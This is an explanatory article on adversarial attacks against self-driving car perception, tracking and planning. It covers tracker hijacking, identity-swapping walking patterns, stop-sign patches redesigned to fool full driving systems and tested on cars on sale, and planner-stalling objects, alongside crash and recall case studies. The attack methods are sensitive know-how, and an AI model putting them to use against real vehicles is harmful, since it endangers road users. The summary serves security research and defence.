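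To estimate the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues fed the measured track positions into a simulator, with the car driving at 20 and 40 km/h. The car crashed or made an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs. It stopped in 91% of the runs with a false obstacle and crashed in 71% of the runs where the real vehicle's tracked position was moved aside. The simulated car didn't see the patch, so the test couldn't show whether the patch would keep working as the car changed speed or direction.

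*PapMOT* (2025) describes another printable patch, designed to make the tracker assign a new identity to an object it is already tracking. In both attacks, the tracker works correctly but receives false input.

### Confusing one object with another

In a crowd, the tracker has more chances to match a box to the wrong track. *F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) exploits this by replacing each pedestrian's box with several false ones around it. The tracker matches one false box to the old track and may start new tracks for the others. When the real box returns, the tracker could match it to any of these tracks.

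They also tested simple misses. Hiding every pedestrian for three frames changed at most about 4% of identities in two trackers, SORT and the newer ByteTrack. Adding the false boxes raised this to 78–89%. The attack altered the pixels of pedestrian videos directly. Zhou and colleagues expect it to work less well against trackers that compare appearance.

An attacker can also confuse a tracker by walking, without any patch, as Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) showed in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*. Their attack works because the matching procedure minimises the total mismatch over all pairs instead of finding the best match for each person separately.

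Suppose two people walk to the right across the image, each in a box 40 pixels wide. One of them, the attacker, hurries up behind the other and suddenly stops. The attacker's box is now at pixel 100, but the filter had predicted 120. The other person is at 118, a little ahead of the predicted 112. With a mismatch of 1 − IoU, the possible pairs are:

| | Attacker's track (120) | Other person's track (112) |
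|---|---|---|
| Attacker's box (100) | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Other person's box (118) | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The correct pairs add up to 0.93 and the swapped pairs to 0.56, so the tracker swaps the two identities.

In a simulator, where a program calculated each step, the attack on SORT always worked. The same movements swapped identities in five other trackers 45% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 16% when two people just crossed paths. Real people using simple rules of thumb did less well, succeeding at most 45% of the time across tests with a rooftop camera and a camera on a car. In those tests, up to 20% of ordinary crossings also led to a mix-up. StrongSORT, which compares appearance and adapts its filter to the quality of each detection, resisted every attempt in five of the six test conditions. In the sixth, where two similarly dressed people walked parallel to the car, 15% of attempts worked.

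An identity swap is a bigger problem for a surveillance system following a suspect than for a car. The car still tracks both people in the right places, and only their histories are wrong. That could make someone walking alongside the car seem to turn into its path, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a car would brake.

### Trackers that learn their own memory

Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter and the matching step with a neural network. The network keeps a query for each object, like the queries in a transformer detector, and passes it from frame to frame, along with a learned summary of the object's appearance and movement. This can help when one object hides another, but an error in the summary also passes to the next frame.

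Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, attacked five such trackers in two ways. One attack fills the limited queries with false objects that look persistent, and the other corrupts the stored summaries so that the network can no longer match objects to their existing tracks. In one example, a single altered frame made the MeMOTR tracker lose every pedestrian, and it began to recover only after 15 clean frames. A tracker with a Kalman filter and a miss limit of 20 would normally keep its tracks through one bad frame.

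On average, corrupting MeMOTR's memory cut its tracking score on crowded scenes from 69.6 to 37.7 out of 100, while the older *Daedalus* attack, which floods the detector with false boxes, cut it only to 62.5. But on another tracker, MOTRv2, *Daedalus* did as much damage as the stronger of the new attacks, which undercuts the claim that older attacks are generally ineffective against learned trackers.

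Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated sound and radio waves interfering with the camera for three frames at a time, which lowered the scores by 5 to 19 points. They used pedestrian videos and had full knowledge of each tracker, and their program took about three seconds to calculate the change to one frame. An attacker on a street would have to prepare the interference before knowing exactly what the camera would see.

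### How long should a track last?

Without an attacker, there is a good case for keeping tracks long after their objects disappear. Pedestrians pass behind parked vans and come out again, and a tracker that has deleted their tracks must start new ones. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) never deletes a track and keeps predicting the object's position while it is out of sight. This avoided 96% of the vehicle identity changes caused by deleting tracks too early.

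But keeping a track longer after its detections stop also prolongs false tracks. With a miss limit of 60 frames, a hijacked track can last two seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to brake hard or swerve for something that isn't there. A limit of 5 frames shortens this to a sixth of a second but makes it far easier to hide a real object. It also doesn't prevent hijacking, which took Jia and colleagues only two to three frames under every setting they tried. Traffic signs may need different rules from moving objects, and some cars on sale keep a sign in memory after the camera has lost it.

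One compromise is to use weak detections to keep old tracks alive but not to start new ones. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes how *SimpleTrack* first matches the confident boxes, then checks whether any low-scoring box fits a track that is still unmatched. If a patch lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.2, just under a threshold of 0.25, her box no longer counts as confident but still keeps her track alive. The method reduced early track drops by 86% for vehicles and 70% for pedestrians, but these drops still caused most of the remaining identity changes. An attacker could also use weak false boxes to keep a hijacked track alive.

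Predictions also become less reliable the longer the tracker goes without a detection. If the woman walking at 1.4 metres a second stops at the kerb just as the detector loses her, two seconds later her track will be 2.8 metres into the road.

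## How does what the car sees become steering and braking?

In the classic design, the planner works from messages that perception and prediction software send many times a second, not from camera images. An object missing from those messages can't affect the car's path. The message formats are public in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, so anyone can check what the messages contain.

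### What the planner receives

Apollo's perception message is mainly a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's ID number, position, heading, velocity, size, outline and type, such as "pedestrian", and how long the tracker has followed it. A programmer's notes on the format, *日记20190408 感知层数据格式* (2019), also list fields for lane markings and for the closest vehicle in the car's path. According to Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview*, the planner combines this message with the route, a detailed map, and the car's own position and speed.

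Autoware's format has more room for uncertainty. According to Autoware's *Planning*, a design document, each object comes with a probability that it exists at all and a probability for each class it might belong to. Its position and velocity come with covariances, which describe how large the errors are likely to be. It can also have up to ten predicted paths, each with its own confidence. For the woman walking towards the crossing, an entry might contain this:

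| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | 0.93 |
| Class | pedestrian 0.8, cyclist 0.2 |
| Position | 40 m ahead, 2.9 m to the side, typical sideways error 0.1 m |
| Velocity | 1.4 m/s towards the car's path, typical error 0.2 m/s |
| Predicted paths | crosses 0.7, stops at the kerb 0.3 |

The planner must also find free space. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) describes how Apollo does this when following a lane. The software starts with the left and right edges of the lane. For each stationary obstacle, it moves the nearer edge inwards if necessary to keep a fixed safety margin between the car and the obstacle. If the remaining gap is narrower than the car, it treats the lane as blocked.

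Openpilot no longer fits this description well. Its network still outputs lane lines, road edges and data about the car ahead, but according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, its learned driving policy doesn't use them. They only feed the display, except for a fallback that uses the data about the car ahead. The earlier version in the "Dirty Road" study steered by the detected lane curve.

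### Forecasts, costs and constraints

The planner also needs a forecast of where the woman will be. The simplest forecast uses the tracker's assumption that she keeps walking at the same speed. At 1.4 metres a second, she covers the 2.9 metres to the middle of the car's path in about 2.1 seconds. The forecast gets less certain the further ahead it goes, because an error of 0.2 metres a second in her speed becomes an error of 0.6 metres in her position after three seconds.

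More complex prediction software also uses the map and the object's class. It may predict that a car in a turning lane will turn and that a pedestrian beside a crossing will cross. Apollo's version outputs possible paths with probabilities and gives each obstacle a priority, according to *Introduce to Apollo(3.5) Prediction Module*, a set of notes on an older release.

Wan and colleagues divide planning into three layers. Route planning chooses the roads. Behavioural planning decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. Local planning turns that decision into an exact path with a speed at each point. In 2022, behavioural planning in industrial systems generally relied on rules written by programmers, partly because engineers can inspect rules and make sure they comply with traffic law.

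Local planners often choose a path by minimising a cost. A simple version is

$$J = \sum_k \left[ w_v (v_k - v_{\text{ref}})^2 + w_a a_k^2 + w_j j_k^2 + w_y y_k^2 \right]$$

Here *k* counts short time steps. At each step, *v* is the car's speed, *v*_ref is its ideal speed, *a* is its acceleration, *j* is its jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) and *y* is its distance from the middle of the lane. The weights *w* set how much each term matters.

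The squared terms favour gentle driving. To stop from 50 km/h, a car can brake at 3 metres per second squared for 4.6 seconds or at 5 for 2.8 seconds. Before weighting, the acceleration term totals about 42 in the first case and 69 in the second. The planner therefore tends to brake early, unless the speed term has a high weight and heavily penalises slowing down.

A plan must satisfy certain constraints, however well it scores otherwise. The car must keep a minimum distance from every object, stay under the speed limit, and not brake or turn harder than its tyres allow. Sometimes no plan meets all of these constraints, for example if someone steps out just in front of the car. The software then needs a fallback, and the choice of fallback can matter as much as the ordinary planning.

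In Autoware, planning produces a trajectory of up to 100 points, each with a time, speed, acceleration and wheel angle, and then starts again with newer data. Apollo's planner runs whenever it receives new messages about predicted obstacles, the car's mechanical state or the car's location, according to *Planning Component Introduction*.

### From the trajectory to the wheel and pedals

The controller compares the car's actual motion with the trajectory and corrects the difference. Many systems control speed with a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

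$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e \, dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

Here *e* is the planned speed minus the actual speed, and *u* is the acceleration command. The constants *K* set how strongly the controller responds to each term. Suppose the car is rolling down a 3% slope, where gravity adds about 0.3 metres per second squared. With only the proportional term and a *K_p* of 0.5, the car would settle at 0.6 metres per second above the planned speed, where the braking command cancels out gravity. The integral term keeps growing while that error lasts, which gradually removes the error. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshoot.

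Steering needs a different method because the car can't move directly sideways. The Stanley controller takes its name from the Stanford University car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. It sets the front wheels' angle to

$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\!\left(\frac{k e}{v}\right)$$

where *ψ* is the angle between the car's heading and the path, *e* the sideways distance from the path to the front axle, *v* the speed and *k* a constant. If the car points along the path but is 0.3 metres to one side, and *k* is 2.5 per second, the wheels turn by about 3 degrees at 50 km/h and by 8.5 degrees at 18 km/h. A faster car covers more ground each second, so it needs a smaller angle to return to the path in the same time.

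Stanley only reacts to the present error. Model-predictive control (MPC) instead simulates the next few seconds and searches for the best sequence of steering commands:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left( q e_{k+1}^2 + r \psi_{k+1}^2 + s u_k^2 \right)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad |u_k| \le u_{\max}$$

Here *uₖ* is the steering angle at step *k*, and *xₖ* is the car's state, which includes its distance *eₖ* from the path and its heading error *ψₖ*. The matrices *A* and *B* are a simplified model of how the car moves, and *q*, *r* and *s* are weights. The car carries out only the first command. At the next step, the controller measures the new position and solves the problem again.

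Autoware's *MPC Lateral Controller* describes a controller of this kind. Its simplest models treat the car as a bicycle, with one front wheel and one rear wheel. One of these models includes a delay between the steering command and the wheels' response. At 108 km/h, a car travels 9 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a controller that ignores a delay of that length will tend to correct too late and then too much. The release notes for *openpilot 0.10* explain that openpilot estimates each car's steering delay while the car is driving. That release also removed MPC from all steering, and from speed control in experimental mode, because the network now outputs a path that starts from the car's current state.

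Cars also differ in the commands they accept. Autoware's *Control component design* gives examples of vehicles that take a steering angle and others that take a motor voltage. Before a command reaches the vehicle, Autoware passes it through a gate that selects between normal and emergency commands. Separate software checks for collisions and lane departures. These checks matter because the controller will accurately follow whatever path it is given, even a wrong one.

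### How far away is too late?

The total distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, a delay of 0.5 seconds uses up 6.7 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 15, for a total of about 22 metres. If the system first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, the car still hits them at about 20 mph, even though the detector, planner and brakes all worked. At 60 mph, the stopping distance is 73 metres.

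Many small delays add up to that half second. Openpilot's network runs 20 times a second, according to the notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, so an object that appears just after one frame isn't captured until the next, up to 0.05 seconds later. The tracker's hit count can add another 0.2 seconds. Planning and building up brake pressure also take time.

The same formula, rearranged, gives the deceleration the car needs to stop within a given distance:

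$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vt)}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a woman 40 metres away needs a gentle deceleration of 2.9 metres per second squared to stop in time. If the system loses track of her for one second, the required deceleration rises to 5. After a second and a half it is almost 8, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, and after two seconds the car can't stop in time.

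### What gets lost between perception and planning

The first thing to go is often uncertainty. A pedestrian who scores just under the detector's threshold never reaches the planner, which then behaves as though the road were certainly empty. Yet the right threshold depends on what the car might do about the object. If *p* is the probability that a hazard is real, braking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

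where *C_f* is the cost of braking for nothing and *C_m* the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly, the car should respond to a probability of just 0.1%. A car that braked hard at every such possibility would hardly move, but it could ease off slightly for one of 20%. The detector can't make that choice, because it doesn't know how fast the car is going or whether the object is in its path.

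Even if a message includes probabilities, the planner may not use them. The simplified Apollo code that Wan and colleagues present adds the same margin around every stationary obstacle, however uncertain its position is.

Delay also makes the message slightly out of date. If two cars approach each other, each travelling at 50 km/h, the gap closes by 5.6 metres in 0.2 seconds. Apollo's objects carry a timestamp, so later software can estimate where they are now. But that correction relies on each object's estimated velocity, and if the velocity is wrong, the corrected position will be wrong too.

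Forecasts often depend on an object's class, so a changed class label can change the forecast even if the measured position is perfect.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

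| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
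| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors picked up Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was moving steadily sideways. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software assumed she had that label's usual goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

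A simple constant-speed forecast from her measured positions would probably have shown much earlier that she would enter the car's lane. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 43 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. By the time it ended, the car couldn't avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually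 in that situation, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Removing the pause alone might not have helped much, because Uber's software also limited how quickly the car's deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had started braking at once under that limit, it would still have been travelling at about 35 mph when it reached her.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results could have been worse.

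The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, not the software, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. The operator had looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The board said an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when braking can't prevent a crash. Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber's estimate is plausible, since the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact.

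### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

The system would have scored well on a test that only checked whether it had detected something at Herzberg's position. Mean average precision would penalise the wrong labels, but no more than it would penalise labelling a parked van as a lorry. A plan-aware metric measures how much an error changes the car's planned motion.

One approach is to weight each missed object by the deceleration the car needs to avoid hitting it. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking after half a second must decelerate at 5.3 metres per second squared to stop for a pedestrian in its path 25 metres ahead. If the pedestrian is 80 metres ahead, the required deceleration is 1.3 metres per second squared, and for someone walking away from the road it is zero. The weakness is that the tester has to decide in advance which objects matter and how they will move.

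A more general method runs the planner twice, once with the true list of objects and once with the detected list, and compares the results. Planning KL-divergence (PKL) does this with a planner that outputs a probability for each place the car might be at each future moment:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x p_t(x) \log \frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

*p_t(x)* is the probability that the car will be at place *x* at time *t* given the true objects, and *q_t(x)* is the same probability given the detected ones. Suppose the car can only stop before a crossing or drive over it. With the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the woman at the kerb and the probability of stopping falls to 0.1, the PKL is about 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car and the probability falls to 0.88, the PKL is about 0.002.

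The PKL score depends on which planner the tester chooses. If that planner gives too little weight to cyclists, missing one will barely change the score. PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is, so an unnecessary but safe stop can score as badly as a failure to stop.

It also covers only one moment at a time, so it can miss small errors that grow in closed-loop driving. Testers can check for these in a simulator by inserting realistic perception errors into the object list, which takes much less computation than generating camera images. Such tests have found errors that are minor by standard metrics but still make a planner fail.

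### Waymo and the flooded road

Better perception scores don't help if the car detects a hazard and then makes the wrong decision. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and carried on. Waymo described the event in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 of its driving systems. According to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the car may "slow and then drive into standing water."

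Waymo left the form's section on the cause blank. One possible explanation is that the software lacked a reliable estimate of the water's depth, which neither a camera nor an ordinary lidar can easily measure from a distance. A car can reasonably slow down for a shallow puddle but should stop for a flood. A planner that weighs both possibilities might compromise by driving slowly into deep water. The risk of being hit from behind might also count against stopping on a fast road.

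On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather rules and changes to its maps. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road, but they don't change how it responds if it does. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy in May.

### Braking for nothing

Unnecessary braking has its own risks, mainly from the traffic behind, so the car can't handle such cases simply by braking more readily. This makes planning much harder.

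In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking, often called phantom braking, in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The complaints concerned Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Tesla's cruise control, not the separate emergency braking system. Drivers on fast roads typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing ahead in the lane. Many described sunny weather with shadows on the road.

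NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action from Tesla. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), records about 25,900 reports but no crashes or injuries. The cars didn't leave their lanes or come to a complete stop, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

A rough calculation supports the agency's view that the danger was low. If a Tesla travelling at 70 mph slows by 15 mph, and the driver behind slows in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 metres. A driver following two seconds behind (63 metres) would still have about 53 metres, while one tailgating at half a second (16 metres) would have about 6 metres.

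Some of the data coincided with Tesla's mid-2021 switch to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to address the braking, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Both facts suggest that the braking was at least partly a software problem. However, complaints had also risen around news coverage and a recall, so they are an imperfect measure of how often the braking happened. NHTSA added that closing the case doesn't rule out a safety defect.

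A robotaxi has no driver to press the accelerator, so if its planner stops for no good reason, it may stay where it is.

### Harmless objects that stop a planner

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan and colleagues looked for ways to make a planner stop or give up a manoeuvre without fooling its sensors. They considered only ordinary objects that left the car enough room to drive, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road. A box in the middle of the lane wouldn't count, because the car should stop for it.

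To judge whether a stop was unnecessary, they wrote rules called planning invariants. One might require the car to keep going if every stationary object is outside the lane and nothing else is in the way. Their program, PlanFuzz, then generated objects that met the rules' conditions and checked whether the planner broke the rules. It also measured how close each attempt came to changing the planner's decision, and based new attempts on the most promising ones.

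PlanFuzz, a testing program, found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. That comparison used starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so finding flaws from scratch would take longer.

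Wan and colleagues tested three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software running. In one test, Autoware stopped on an open road because of boxes entirely outside the lane and was still there half an hour later. In another, Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because it treated parked bicycles as traffic that had arrived first. In the third, Apollo would not move into an empty lane because a car was following behind it. These were closed-loop tests, so they show system-level success, though only in simulation.

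The team also recorded lidar data from a real car as a person drove it past a box and a rubbish bin. When they fed the recording to Autoware, it detected both objects correctly but planned to stop in every frame. The planner wrongly treated harmless objects as obstacles, so better object detection would not have helped.

Probably only one of the nine flaws was a programming error. The others came from cautious design choices, such as wide safety margins or pessimistic assumptions about what a pedestrian or vehicle would do next. Smaller margins would remove some of the flaws but could let the car pass too close to a real hazard. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed, since a slow car needs less room. A car could then drive slowly past the boxes, but choosing the right margin for every speed and type of road would take a lot of testing.

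Wan and colleagues tested 2022-era open-source software, so their results don't show whether the private planners in commercial robotaxis have the same flaws. They also point to a video of a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. They suspected the planner because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo published no official explanation. Remote staff tried to help twice and made things worse, and the trip ended more than ten minutes late.

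## Does fooling one stage make the whole car misbehave?

A car can still drive correctly when its detector makes a mistake. To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the sign off the planner's list of objects until the car is too close to stop. Most published patches have failed to do this when researchers tested them on more than the detector alone, but a few have succeeded. A planner can also make mistakes when its list is perfect, as Autoware did when it stopped for boxes outside its lane.

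### Few studies tested the whole system

For years, researchers rarely tested whether fooling one stage made the whole car misbehave. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers in 2022 and found that over 86% of the work concerned perception and none concerned prediction or planning. Only 16 of the 63 attacks and defenses they counted were tested on the whole system, in a simulator or a real vehicle. For camera-based object detection, the most popular subject, the share was 7.4%. By contrast, every attack study in drone security included such a test.

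Cost is part of the reason. Shen and colleagues cite a price of about $250,000 for a self-driving research car, and a team also needs a site where the car can misbehave safely. Simulators are cheaper, but researchers have to modify them before adding an attack.

To save others that work, the team built PASS, a platform that connects driving software to a simulator and lets researchers swap in different detectors, attacks and defenses. They used it to test three attacks that hide stop signs, at speeds from 10 to 30 mph. The patterns from Eykholt's and Zhao's teams never made the car cross the stop line. The third attack, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it succeeded only at 10 mph.

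The tracker explains most of this. It dropped a sign only after 40 missed frames in a row, which is two seconds at 20 frames a second, and the car braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared. To remove the track before braking begins, a patch has to hide the sign for two unbroken seconds while the car is still outside its braking distance:

| Speed | Distance covered in 2 s | Braking distance | Patch must work from |
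|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 9 m | 3 m | 12 m |
| 20 mph | 18 m | 12 m | 30 m |
| 30 mph | 27 m | 26 m | 53 m |

ShapeShifter works best at roughly the distances where a car travelling at 10 mph needs to detect the stop sign in order to stop in time. A car travelling at 30 mph is already braking by the time it gets that close.

### Five attacks and no missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested stop-sign attacks at ordinary town speeds. They tried five combinations of attack and detector, using four detectors, the patterns from Eykholt's and Zhao's teams, and a 2022 attack called FTE ("Fooling the Eyes").

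Wang's team printed full-size signs and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They put each sign at the roadside, where a driver would pass it, whereas earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign. For each stretch of about five metres, they measured how often the detector missed the sign.

They then drove a simulated car towards a virtual stop sign and deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. If the detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, they deleted a random 60% of the simulated car's detections at that distance. The rest of the software was realistic, with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot.

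Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the combination. But the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The patches failed at the distances where the car needed to detect the sign in order to stop. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLO v3 still detected it with Zhao's pattern in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

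The 71% figure also overstates how well the best attack worked. It comes from the sticker pattern tested on YOLO v2, which couldn't detect even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. The average counts those misses as successes. By the same measure, a clean sign has a "success rate" of 66% in Wang and colleagues' data. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

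The absence of violations depends partly on how hard the car can brake. A further test of FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 mph varied the braking limit and the tracker's settings. With a limit of 6 metres per second squared, the original attack never succeeded. With a limit of 3.4, it succeeded in as many as half the runs, and the average over all six settings was 18%. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance at that speed from about 20 metres to 36, so the car must detect the sign from farther away, where the patch hides it almost completely.

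### Designing an attack around the car

Wang's team then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. Their method, SysAdv, makes two changes to how an attacker optimises a patch.

One of SysAdv's changes is to weight each apparent size of the sign by how often a moving car's camera records it. Earlier attacks weighted all sizes equally. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide grows from 25 to 30 pixels as the car drives from 30 metres away to 25. Close up, it grows from 145 to 150 pixels in 17 centimetres. At a steady speed, the camera therefore records about 29 times as many frames during the distant change as during the near one. In general, the number of frames at a given size *s*, and so the weight SysAdv gives that size, is proportional to 1/*s*².

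The other change in SysAdv is to concentrate on the distances where detecting the sign can affect the outcome. When the car is too far away, the detector can't find even an unaltered sign, and once the car is within braking distance of the sign, detecting it no longer helps.

With the original patches, the car had never run the sign. With both changes, it ran the sign in these shares of simulated runs:

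| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark speeds the team excluded because the car didn't always stop for a clean sign. The average is about 70%, compared with 20% for the size weighting alone and 28% for the narrower range of distances alone.

This jump came from a fairly modest change in the share of frames missed. On YOLO v5, that share rose from 41% to 62% overall, and from 27% to 57% in the stretch that mattered. Because tracking creates a threshold, a slight improvement can take a patch that falls just short of it from never succeeding to succeeding every time.

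Higher speeds helped these attacks because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where the patches worked best. At 25 mph, the car could wait until about 10 metres from the line to start braking. The YOLO v5 patch hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, so it never succeeded at that speed. The 10% in the table comes from a version with a smoother pattern. ShapeShifter did better at low speed in the PASS tests because it worked best close up, so no speed is safest against every patch.

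Older attacks worked better against pedestrian detection than against stop-sign detection. When a simulated pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed with an earlier pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. With the redesigned attack, this rose to 82%. According to the paper's summary, none of the earlier attacks the team tested affected the whole system, but this is true only of the stop-sign attacks.

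The simulation left out several things that could raise or lower these numbers. The patch never appeared in the virtual camera's images, so the test couldn't measure how braking or a change of angle would alter its effect. The software chose the missed frames at random, whereas real misses tend to come in runs, so the simulation may have underestimated both the old and new attacks. It may also have overestimated them, because the simulated car had no lidar to confirm a pedestrian and no map that marked the stop sign, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the attack would work on a real driving system.

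### Patches against cars on sale

Most of the same team then tried published patches on cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five possible models, including the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested.

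One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only 25 mph speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack. They rebuilt the same three attacks with YOLO v5 and again with Faster R-CNN, which gave them six patches for each function. They drove past each of the 30 combinations three times. These were black-box transfer attacks, since manufacturers don't publish their networks.

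The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit as the car passed the sign. These cars display a new speed limit only from the point where it applies.

The results were consistent across runs, with 28 combinations failing all three times and two succeeding all three times. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both signs. One used the sticker attack built on Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao's attack built on YOLO v5. The same function still recognised the stop sign under the other four patches, and none of the six worked against the car's speed limit function. FTE failed every time, although its designers had reported fooling an unnamed commercially available car.

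Two successes out of 30 is 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks, but mostly on single frames and research detectors. The new figure covers a car's whole approach to a sign, so part of the drop comes from the stricter measure. The team had to reconstruct the attacks because none of the designers had published their code. On the original detectors, the reconstructions did about as well as the original attacks or better, so poor copying probably doesn't explain the failures.

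Three runs are also very few, since a patch that works 60% of the time has a 6% chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would change little, because each approach already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. That is reasonable for the same sign in the same light, but it doesn't cover rain or dusk.

The two successes are still worrying. When their designers tested these attacks on unfamiliar research detectors, they succeeded less than 50% of the time, and the stickers less than 20%. At least one manufacturer had therefore sold a function that was easier to fool in this way than research detectors. The team informed all four manufacturers and suggested possible causes, such as an older network or a setting meant to reduce false alarms, but couldn't look inside the car to find out.

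### A sign that the car remembers

To find out why so many patches failed, the team tested the cars' memory. They parked each car, showed it a real sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been.

In every trial, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute. All three displayed the speed limit as they passed the spot where the sign had been, and one also kept its stop-sign warning on until it passed the stop sign's former location. A tracker would normally have dropped the object within three seconds. These cars seem to store the sign's type and location and clear the entry only when they pass that point.

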